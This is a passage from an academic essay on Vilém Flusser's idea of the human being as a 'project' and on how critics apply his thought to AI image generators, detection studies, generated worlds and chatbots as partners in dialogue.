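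Flusser calls the resulting view of human beings a negative anthropology. In Joisten's English, a person is "a nothing in nothing", a knot of relations that connect nothing. This is like a knot in a fishing net, which leaves no separate thing behind when someone unties it. Flusser says that people who see themselves in this way can begin to negate the nothing, and that negative anthropology is "above all a practice". His short form, "neg-anthropology", sounds like "negentropy", a term for the opposite of disorder, which fits his view that people produce improbable things in a world that tends towards the probable.

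An example of our own may make the double negative less strange. Two strangers agree to play chess every Thursday. The arrangement was not already inside either of them, and it will last only as long as they keep it up, but it gives each somewhere to be and someone who will notice if they stay away. They have made something new, but they did not make themselves out of nothing, because both had to exist already and know how to play chess.

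The theory also doesn't explain why anyone should begin. Joisten notes that people who have reached this zero point can either sink into apathy or start to put themselves and the world together again. Flusser urges the second, but discovering that one is a knot gives no reason to choose one over the other.

### Dialogue and responsibility

Flusser looks for the missing reason in other people. As a teenager in Prague, he and his future wife Edith Barth heard a lecture by Martin Buber, the Jewish philosopher of dialogue, and Sander records that it made a deep impression on both. Buber distinguished between speaking to someone as "you" and treating someone as "it". Campanelli explains that, for Flusser, there is no "I" or "you" until two people talk. By answering, I recognise the other person and take on a responsibility that outlasts the conversation. The German word for responsibility, *Verantwortung*,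 contains the word for answer.

Computer networks mattered to Flusser because they bring distant people near. He called their technology a technique for loving one's neighbour. According to Bröckling, Flusser thought that responsibility grows with closeness. Responsibilities to particular people would replace a general responsibility to everyone.

This gives projects a purpose that the essay lacks, but it leaves out anyone who never joins the conversation. If the factory that makes my telephone poisons a river, the people downstream may have a claim on me even if they have never sent me a message. Flusser's remarks on values make it harder to explain why they would. Stabrey quotes a passage from the book where Flusser says that there are no values, and that what ought to be emerges only in technology. But if a technology connected people in order to deceive them, the standard for judging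 it would then seem to come from the technology itself, and we could not correct it by appealing to responsibility.

### Designing a family

The chapter on families shows how Flusser designs something. According to Stabrey, Flusser starts with a play on words, linking "generation" with *genu*, the Latin for knee. Most linguists trace the two words to separate roots, though some have connected them through a custom in which a father acknowledged a newborn by setting it on his knee.

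Flusser then turns to kneeling in the medieval house. On the workshop floor, people knelt before a master, who knelt before God. Birth, in the rooms above, also involved kneeling. The storeys of the house showed the order of the family. Today, he says, people squat in front of the television instead of kneeling. Because the posture that expressed the old order has gone, families no longer have to follow that order, and people can design alternatives. Stabrey thinks Flusser foresaw today's patchwork families, in which people belong together by choice instead of blood.

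Families of this kind are older than Flusser suggests, since Roman aristocrats adopted grown men as their heirs. Still, people have recently designed family forms that earlier law did not provide for. Since 2014, for example, California courts have been able to recognise more than two legal parents when having only two would harm the child. A court order can therefore make three adults who raise a child together its legal parents, even if they are not all biologically related to the child, without any need for a computed world.

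The case fits Flusser's idea that people become what they are through relations, but it also shows a limit to design. A baby can't negotiate the terms of its family, and the adults owe it food and care long before it can respond to them. If one of the three adults later loses interest, the obligation remains. The adults start the family as a project, but the child, like all children before it, is thrown into it in Heidegger's sense.

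### How much of the human being remains

Joisten thinks Flusser has designed human beings out of existence. She says he wants them to free themselves from their biological limits, and that he replaces nature, blood, necessity and the body with art, choice, freedom and intellect. Flusser believed this would bring out what is specifically human. Joisten replies that he does not understand what he is saying, because someone who dissolves into a network can no longer say "I" and disappears into a "we". She calls his position trans-anthropocentrism, meaning that it goes beyond the human being altogether.

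Flusser's defence is a metaphor from the book's chapter on cities. He says we can speak of the death of the human subject only in the sense that a butterfly is the death of the larva. But the butterfly and the larva are the same animal, so the comparison requires something that survives the change. Flusser has already denied that people have a core that could survive it.

Campanelli is less sure that Flusser leaves humanism behind. Flusser abandons the individual as the highest value and sees people and technology as a unity. But he puts dialogue in the individual's place and describes a responsible bond with people who used to be far away. Campanelli concludes that by reviving Buber's philosophy for the age of networks, Flusser may have been refusing to accept that machines should rule human beings entirely.

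The two critics partly mean different things by "human". Joisten means a creature with a body and a life of its own, while Campanelli means someone who answers to others. Flusser keeps more of Campanelli's sense than of Joisten's. But people answer to each other largely because they have bodies that can go hungry or get hurt, and a knot that needed nothing would give its neighbours little to be responsible for. Joisten's objection therefore also affects the part of humanism that Campanelli finds in Flusser.

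### Whether a project can act

Bröckling asks whether a project can do anything. An action seems to need someone who intends it and a world in which it has effects, and Flusser has dissolved both. Flusser saw the difficulty himself, asking in a 1989 manuscript whether it was not still necessary to speak of a "subjective" intention.

Bröckling answers that dialogue extends the subject rather than dissolving it. A person at a networked computer is both the one who projects and part of what emerges, and can still reflect, take a position and negotiate with others. He adds that networks bring decisions and actions closer together. He relies here on Flusser's 1979 essay about QUBE, an American cable television service whose viewers could respond to programmes by pressing buttons. Viewers of ordinary television could only form an opinion. In the new situation, deciding would already mean having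 acted, so people would be directly responsible for their decisions.

Speed is not enough for responsibility, though. Suppose a hundred people edit an online map, and a driver follows a wrong entry into a river. Every edit took effect immediately, but to find out who is answerable we have to ask who knew about the error and who could have corrected it. We ask this about people who persist from one edit to the next. Krtilova's worry that a computed thought cannot criticise its own program applies in practice here, because someone has to be able to step back from the map and check it. Bröckling's version is more convincing than Flusser's essay because it allows for such a person, but it does so by keeping the subject that Flusser says we can no longer be.

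In a chapter of *In the Swarm* also called "From Subject to Project", the philosopher Byung-Chul Han (2017) accepts that people now see themselves as projects but denies that this has freed them. He argues that they now compel themselves to perform and improve, and end up exploiting themselves. A freelance designer, to give our own example, has no boss to tell her to stop work, so she is still editing her online profile at midnight. Han also rejects the hope that networks would teach us to love our neighbours, because he thinks they encourage narcissism.

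Flusser could reply that the designer is not yet a project. A project exists only in relations with others, but she treats herself as a separate individual whose value she has to raise, and so makes herself an object to work on. Flusser had also seen some of the danger. Campanelli reports that from 1986 he voiced doubts in several public talks, fearing that people whom machines had freed from dealing with objects would begin to treat and manipulate one another as objects.

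If nobody whom a network exploits counts as a project, as this reply holds, then no amount of exploitation could show that Flusser was wrong. The idea of the project might still serve as an ideal for criticising networks, but in the essay he presents the change from subject to project as something that has already happened to us. Han's objection applies to that claim, and Flusser's theory of dialogue does not answer it. Even Eck and Link, in *Mit anderen unsterblich werden*, a sympathetic article on that theory, ask whether the structure of the network may prevent direct dialogue.

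### Who "we" are

Flusser's division of society into a few programmers and the many they program weakens the essay's "we". He writes that the few produce the models by which everyone else lives, and that they program advertisements, films and political platforms. (The Slovene text adds that the manipulated cannot escape responsibility for this. Flusser presumably wrote that they cannot give an account of it, meaning that they don't see what is happening.) He says the alternative worlds express a level of consciousness that most people cannot share and therefore do not want to, and he calls these worlds the designs of a ruling elite. He then remarks that this division, however dramatic it sounds, is not the heart of the matter, and a few pages later he announces that "we" are no longer subjects.

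If "we" means the programmers, the announcement may be true, but then most people have only exchanged a given world for one that somebody else designed. If it means everyone, Flusser is expressing a hope. He held this hope elsewhere too, and Bröckling describes his ideal of a network without spectators, in which all participants program together. But Flusser could also be harsh about those who did not keep up. In his 1987 book on writing, he blamed a relapse into barbarism on people who used computers without having learned to think in the new way.

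Flusser's metaphors are also inconsistent. At the end of "Digital Apparition", we are headlights that project alternative worlds into the void. In another essay, *Hintergründe*, he compares the coming society to a cinema screen. Campanelli quotes him as saying that we project meaning onto this screen as knots in its fabric, not as projectors. The headlight metaphor suits the few who write the programs, but most people are closer to the knots, because they help to carry an image whose source they do not control.

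Learning to program would change this only in part. Someone who builds a castle in an online game has designed a piece of an alternative world, and may have become an architect of sorts. But the company that runs the game still decides which blocks exist, what they cost and when to switch off the server. To count among Flusser's "we", the builder would also need some say in those decisions, and Flusser doesn't explain in the essay how people would get it.

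## Readings of Flusser beside AI-generated media

Computers can build bodies out of points, and on the first page of "Digital Apparition" Flusser writes that people could give these bodies artificial intelligence "of the type of Turing's man" (our translation) and then hold a dialogue with them. The name recalls Alan Turing, the mathematician who proposed in 1950 to judge a machine by whether its written conversation could pass for a person's. People can now have such a conversation on a phone, or generate a picture by describing it. Several critics have read Flusser alongside these machines, and they disagree about how well his ideas apply to them.

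### What he meant by artificial intelligence

*La caméra photographique est une intelligence artificielle* lists Flusser's uses of the term "artificial intelligence" between 1982 and 1991. Its author, Lenot, found 28 in the French texts, 19 in the 1985 book on technical images and 23 in the 1987 book on writing. The meanings vary widely. Lenot's title comes from a 1985 lecture in which Flusser calls the camera an artificial intelligence because it automates the shaping of information. Elsewhere Flusser counts chimpanzees at typewriters as very primitive artificial intelligences, and describes a book as a piece of an artificial intelligence because it is an artificial memory. Lenot concludes that these uses are "obviously unrelated" to today's. He could not search everything Flusser wrote, and his list omits the passage on Turing's man.

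"Unrelated" is a little strong. In the book on writing, Flusser expects artificial intelligences to learn to speak and to produce a steady stream of new poems. In the book on technical images, he expects people and machines to work so closely on pictures that nobody could separate their contributions, though he thinks only people can say "no" to the whole process. Lenot himself calls some of these visions premonitory.

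Lenot's list opens *Vilém Flusser and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a special issue of Flusser Studies, an online journal devoted to Flusser, with 29 contributions. The *Introduction*, by Lenot and his co-editor Baruch Gottlieb, quotes the passage on negative anthropology from *Vom Subjekt zum Projekt*, but most of the critics below rely on Flusser's books about photography, technical images and writing, or on shorter essays and interviews, and hardly mention "Digital Apparition". This affects what they ask, because the earlier books are about what an apparatus does to the people who use it, whereas the late essay is about whether its products can be real. Comparisons with the essay are therefore ours unless we attribute them to a critic.

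### Whether a program can produce anything new

Flusser divided history into an age of writing and an age of technical images. Raley and Samolsky (2023), in *Does AI Have a Future?*, argue that artificial intelligence belongs to both. Working mainly from his books on writing and technical images, they find that Flusser expected machines to take over writing and to "make better history than we do". He also saw them as the most advanced producers of the images that would end history. An image generator illustrates their point, since the user types text and gets an image. Raley and Samolsky trace the tension to Flusser's wavering over whether such machines could create anything or only follow instructions quickly.

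Tratnik, in *Flusser on Artificial Intelligence*, thinks AI systems only follow instructions. She starts from Flusser's book on photography and from an *Artforum* essay in which he distinguishes true creativity, which produces something radically new, from variation on existing elements. She says an apparatus can only produce variations, because its program contains every possible result in advance and the user picks among them.

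Tratnik also says that Flusser never addressed artificial intelligence explicitly, but Lenot's list shows that he did. Tratnik adds that Flusser's apparatus does not learn, yet in a 1984 essay on art and computers, Flusser warned that programs could "automatically learn from our behavior to program us ever more effectively". This sounds more like a social media feed than an image generator, though a program that learns this way is not fixed.

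The larger difficulty is that containing every result in advance is a very weak limit. In our example, a grid of 100 by 100 points, each black or white, allows 2^10,000 pictures, a number with 3,011 digits. These include every black-and-white drawing anyone could make at that size, so a great draughtsman working on this grid also "only" selects one of them, and he is distinguished by which one he selects and why.

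Tratnik has a better argument available: a trained model can produce only pictures that resemble its training material. But then we have to find out how far a particular model can depart from that material, and we can't deduce that from the general idea of a program. Tratnik herself wonders whether the false statements and garbled pictures that AI systems produce might come close to invention, since Flusser held that new information comes about by mistake or chance.

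Marburger rejects that possibility in *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence(s) with Vilém Flusser*. He draws on shorter essays and lectures in which Flusser describes creativity as the insertion of noise, meaning foreign elements, into an existing context. Marburger says that calculated processes can only simulate noise and therefore "simply preclude surprises". He cites Frieder Nake, a pioneer of computer art whose *Random Polygons* of the 1960s used numbers that only looked random. Nake later called calculated chance a contradiction in terms.

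Nake is right about the numbers, but surprise depends on what somebody expected. Mandelbrot's program contained no chance, and he still misread its output. An image generator could also take its random numbers from radioactive decay, which is as close to pure chance as anyone can get. By Marburger's argument, this would remove the obstacle to creativity, yet nobody looking at the pictures could tell the difference.

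### Pictures from rules and pictures from photographs

Flusser had in mind synthetic images like the Mandelbrot set, which follow from a rule that someone can write down. Kerinska bases a classification on this in *The Destiny of the Technical Image*. A photograph records light from a thing. A conventional computer graphic follows an explicit mathematical model, which a specialist can inspect. An AI-generated image comes from statistical patterns in a vast collection of earlier images, rather than from an object or an explicit model. Kerinska takes her idea of the technical image from Flusser's earlier books and adds the AI-generated class herself.

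She explains the process with the image generator Midjourney, which uses a method called diffusion. It starts from a cloud of random pixels and removes the noise in steps, guided by the user's description, until a picture appears. A toy calculation of ours shows where the earlier images come in. Suppose one pixel in a training photograph has brightness 0.5. The developers' software shrinks that value and mixes in a random number, here −0.5:

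0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.1.

The network receives the 0.1, along with all the other spoiled pixels and the photograph's caption, and estimates the random number. If it outputs −0.5, one can recover the original value, since (0.1 + 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.5. Training adjusts the network over an enormous number of such exercises until its estimates are good. To make a new picture, the software gives the network only random numbers and a prompt. There is no photograph to recover, so the repeated estimates determine the picture.

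Zylinska (2024), in *Diffused Seeing*, examines where the photographs come from. Stable Diffusion, another generator, relies on a public collection of 5.85 billion captioned images, which an automated program gathered from sites such as Pinterest and Flickr. She argues that machine vision therefore remains photographic, and that computer scientists too readily treat photographs as windows onto the world. The leader of an earlier image collection, when asked why it used photographs, replied that her team hadn't really stopped to think much about it. Zylinska's evidence on this point is strong. Her evidence is thinner when she treats "diffusion" as a metaphor for a wider dissolution of knowledge and politics, because a picture generator works in the opposite direction, from noise to order.

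This changes Flusser's contrast between things made and things given. A generated picture is made, but from billions of photographs, each of which depended on light from something that was there. Like Flusser's synthetic airplane, a generated one needs no particular real airplane, but it does need many photographs of real ones. The generated picture also models a possible photograph rather than a possible airplane. An engineer can use Flusser's kind of model to work out whether the airplane would fly, whereas the airplane in a generated picture may look perfect but have wings too small to lift it.

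Kerinska puts AI-generated images in a new class, but Marburger says that they stay on the same level as earlier digital images. Both critics can be right, since the two kinds of image consist of the same calculated points but are produced in different ways. Kerinska goes too far when she calls the inside of a neural network fundamentally uninterpretable, because researchers have identified parts that respond to recognisable things, although nobody can read a generator the way they can read the formula x² + c.

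She is also too sure that nobody can recover the training images from the output. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues got Stable Diffusion to reproduce about a hundred of its training images almost exactly, mostly ones that appeared many times in the training set.

### The moon in the phone

Few people who take a picture with a phone think they are using an image generator. Chefalo and Aubry, in *The Non-deterministic Apparatus*, describe a Samsung feature that recognises the moon and "enhances" it with detail learned from earlier moon pictures. They say the owner of such a phone can no longer photograph the real moon, but note that the owner can switch the feature off.

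In 2023, a Reddit user tested how a phone photographs the moon. He shrank a picture of the moon, blurred it until the craters were gone, displayed it on a monitor and photographed the monitor with the phone from across a dark room. The phone's photo showed craters. They could not have come from the light, because the picture on the monitor no longer contained them.

Chefalo and Aubry, who build on Flusser's photography book and his essay on the gesture of photographing, see a shift from images that are a trace of one moment to images that are an average of many. "Average" is the wrong word, at least for image generators. If half the traffic lights in a collection are red and half are green, their average is a murky yellow, but a generator asked for a traffic light will normally produce a red one or a green one, because it draws from the range of what it has learned.

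Their more important point is that the phone would miss a change in the moon until someone updated its training pictures. This bears on Flusser's suspicion that science only recovers what it has projected. An ordinary camera can record something nobody expected, as astronomers did with Mercury. A phone that fills in the expected craters fits Flusser's description much better than physics does. But the moon's place in the sky still comes from the light that enters the lens. The picture is therefore partly given and partly made, and the phone's owner cannot easily tell which part is which.

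### The user as designer

The essay's designers of worlds "arrange points according to precisely formulated programs" (our translation). Someone who types "a red chair by a window" into an image generator has formulated no program. A picture of a thousand by a thousand points, with three colour values each, consists of three million numbers, and those six words leave nearly all of them open. Chefalo and Aubry point out that the same prompt gives a different picture each time, because the software adds a fresh random number. They also argue that users can generate only what they can describe, and only where the training data connects the description with images. (Kerinska mentions that many systems accept sketches and pictures as well, which loosens the first limit.)

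The user resembles a client more than an architect. A client says what she wants, looks at the drawings and sends them back for changes. Repeating this process can still amount to design. Suppose the software offers four pictures, she chooses one, and it offers four variations on that. After ten rounds she has chosen one of 4^10 possible paths, or about a million. If she had a reason for each choice, she shaped much of the result, whereas if she took the first picture offered, she contributed only a six-word prompt.

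Raley and Samolsky recall a passage from Flusser's book on writing that suits this case better than anything in "Digital Apparition". Flusser imagines a future reader at a screen who combines information using methods that an artificial intelligence suggests, but who "can also apply his own criteria". This reader is a more modest figure than the designer of worlds and a more accurate forecast.

Some artists intervene earlier in the process. Flusser Studies presents the photographer Lionel Bayol-Thémines, who installs models on his own computer to escape the restrictions of online services and pushes them towards pictures they would not normally produce. Julie Martin's article in the issue discusses Minne Atairu and Nora Al-Badri, who work on the collections of images from which a model learns. Their work comes closer to what Flusser called projecting, since whoever chooses the training pictures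 affects every picture the model produces. However, choosing billions of pictures takes a large company, so the division between programmers and programmed has moved but not disappeared.

### Telling the worlds apart

Psychologists and engineers have tested a narrower version of Flusser's forecast about the two tables by asking whether people can distinguish generated pictures from photographs. For *How Good Are Humans at Detecting AI-Generated Images?* (2025), Roca and colleagues at Microsoft used an online quiz that showed players a random mixture of real and generated images. More than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements, of which 62% were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People would get the same score if they recognised 24% of the images for certain and guessed the rest. Players did best with portraits and worst with landscapes.

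Images of faces alone can be harder to judge. Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Training Human Super-Recognizers' Detection and Discrimination of AI-Generated Faces*, found that untrained people with ordinary abilities identified only 31% of generated faces as generated, fewer than they would have by guessing. People with an exceptional memory for faces identified 41%. After a few minutes of instruction about typical flaws, such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth, comparable groups identified 51% and 64%, respectively. Image generators have improved since these tests, and such instruction will help only as long as they still produce these flaws.

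Flusser was largely right about pictures, but density had little to do with it. In such a test, the photograph and the generated image appear on the same screen with the same number of points. The generated image fools people because its points are in plausible places. The tests also don't address his example of the table, because they compare one picture with another, and nobody in the Microsoft quiz mistook a landscape on the screen for a physical one.

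Worlds that people can move around in come closer to what Flusser described. In August 2025 Google DeepMind presented Genie 3, a model that turns a written description into a scene users can explore in real time. It generated 24 frames a second at 1280 by 720 pixels and kept a scene consistent for a few minutes. Marburger sees AI-supported virtual reality as a move towards Flusser's alternative realities, but adds that people can still tell it from a reality they experience as more solid.

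How a computed world stays consistent matters more than how long it lasts, since the duration will increase. An ordinary computer game stores the position of a wall, so the wall is still there after the player turns away. Genie 3 stored no such plan and produced each frame from the earlier frames and the user's movements. DeepMind put its visual memory at about a minute. If the user turned round after that, the model might have had to generate a new wall. A computed typewriter would stay on a computed table because typewriters in videos usually stay on tables.

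Flusser's own example of an impossible thing, the four-dimensional body, shows how calculated pictures differ from those produced by a model trained on pictures. A four-dimensional cube has 16 corners with four edges meeting at each, and since every edge joins two corners, it has 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges. A program that calculates the cube's shadow on a screen draws all 32 by following the rule. A model that has learned from pictures can produce a convincing tangle of lines with the wrong number of edges. If a chatbot is asked to write the program instead, the picture is again calculated, as Flusser had in mind. Flusser promised worlds that would realise whatever people can think mathematically, but generated worlds mostly realise what people can describe, and only as far as it resembles something already filmed.

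### The machine as a partner in dialogue

In *Most-Historical Apparatus*, Gottlieb asks whether a chatbot could satisfy the hopes that Flusser placed in dialogue. He relies on *Crisis of Linearity* and on late interviews. In one interview, Flusser says that the computer image "is the other person", because people can send each other images and rework them. Flusser is describing an exchange between humans, not between a human and a chatbot.

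Gottlieb objects that Flusser "always assumes equal agency of all parties". Buber's meeting of "I" and "you" fails if one side merely uses the other, and a chatbot's role is to serve its user. The company that owns the chatbot decides which topics it refuses to discuss, its tone and how long its answers may be. Gottlieb extends the objection to dialogue between people. Men had time to argue in the Jewish house of study, which he takes as Flusser's model, because women did the housework. Flusser knew of the problem. He wrote to a friend in 1979 that Greek democracy rested on slavery and oppressed women, but he did not pursue the point.

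The objection is sound, and it does not depend on Gottlieb's conclusion that only a socialist revolution would make the dialogue equal. Some of his evidence is weaker. He reports a liberal, anti-communist tendency in his own experiments with several chatbots, and blames it on the use of Wikipedia in training. Such experiments might reveal a tendency, but they can't show which of many sources produced it.

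Marburger rejects the chatbot as a partner for a different reason, saying that a machine without consciousness cannot address anyone as "you". Raley and Samolsky think Flusser left the possibility of a creative and ethical dialogue between people and machines to be worked out. Flusser's idea that answering someone creates a lasting responsibility offers a way to approach such a dialogue without first settling what consciousness is. For example, a chatbot might tell a man that it will ask on Friday how his operation went. If the company replaces the model and deletes the stored conversations before then, he won't be asked. He can complain to the company, but nobody there knew about the operation or promised to ask.
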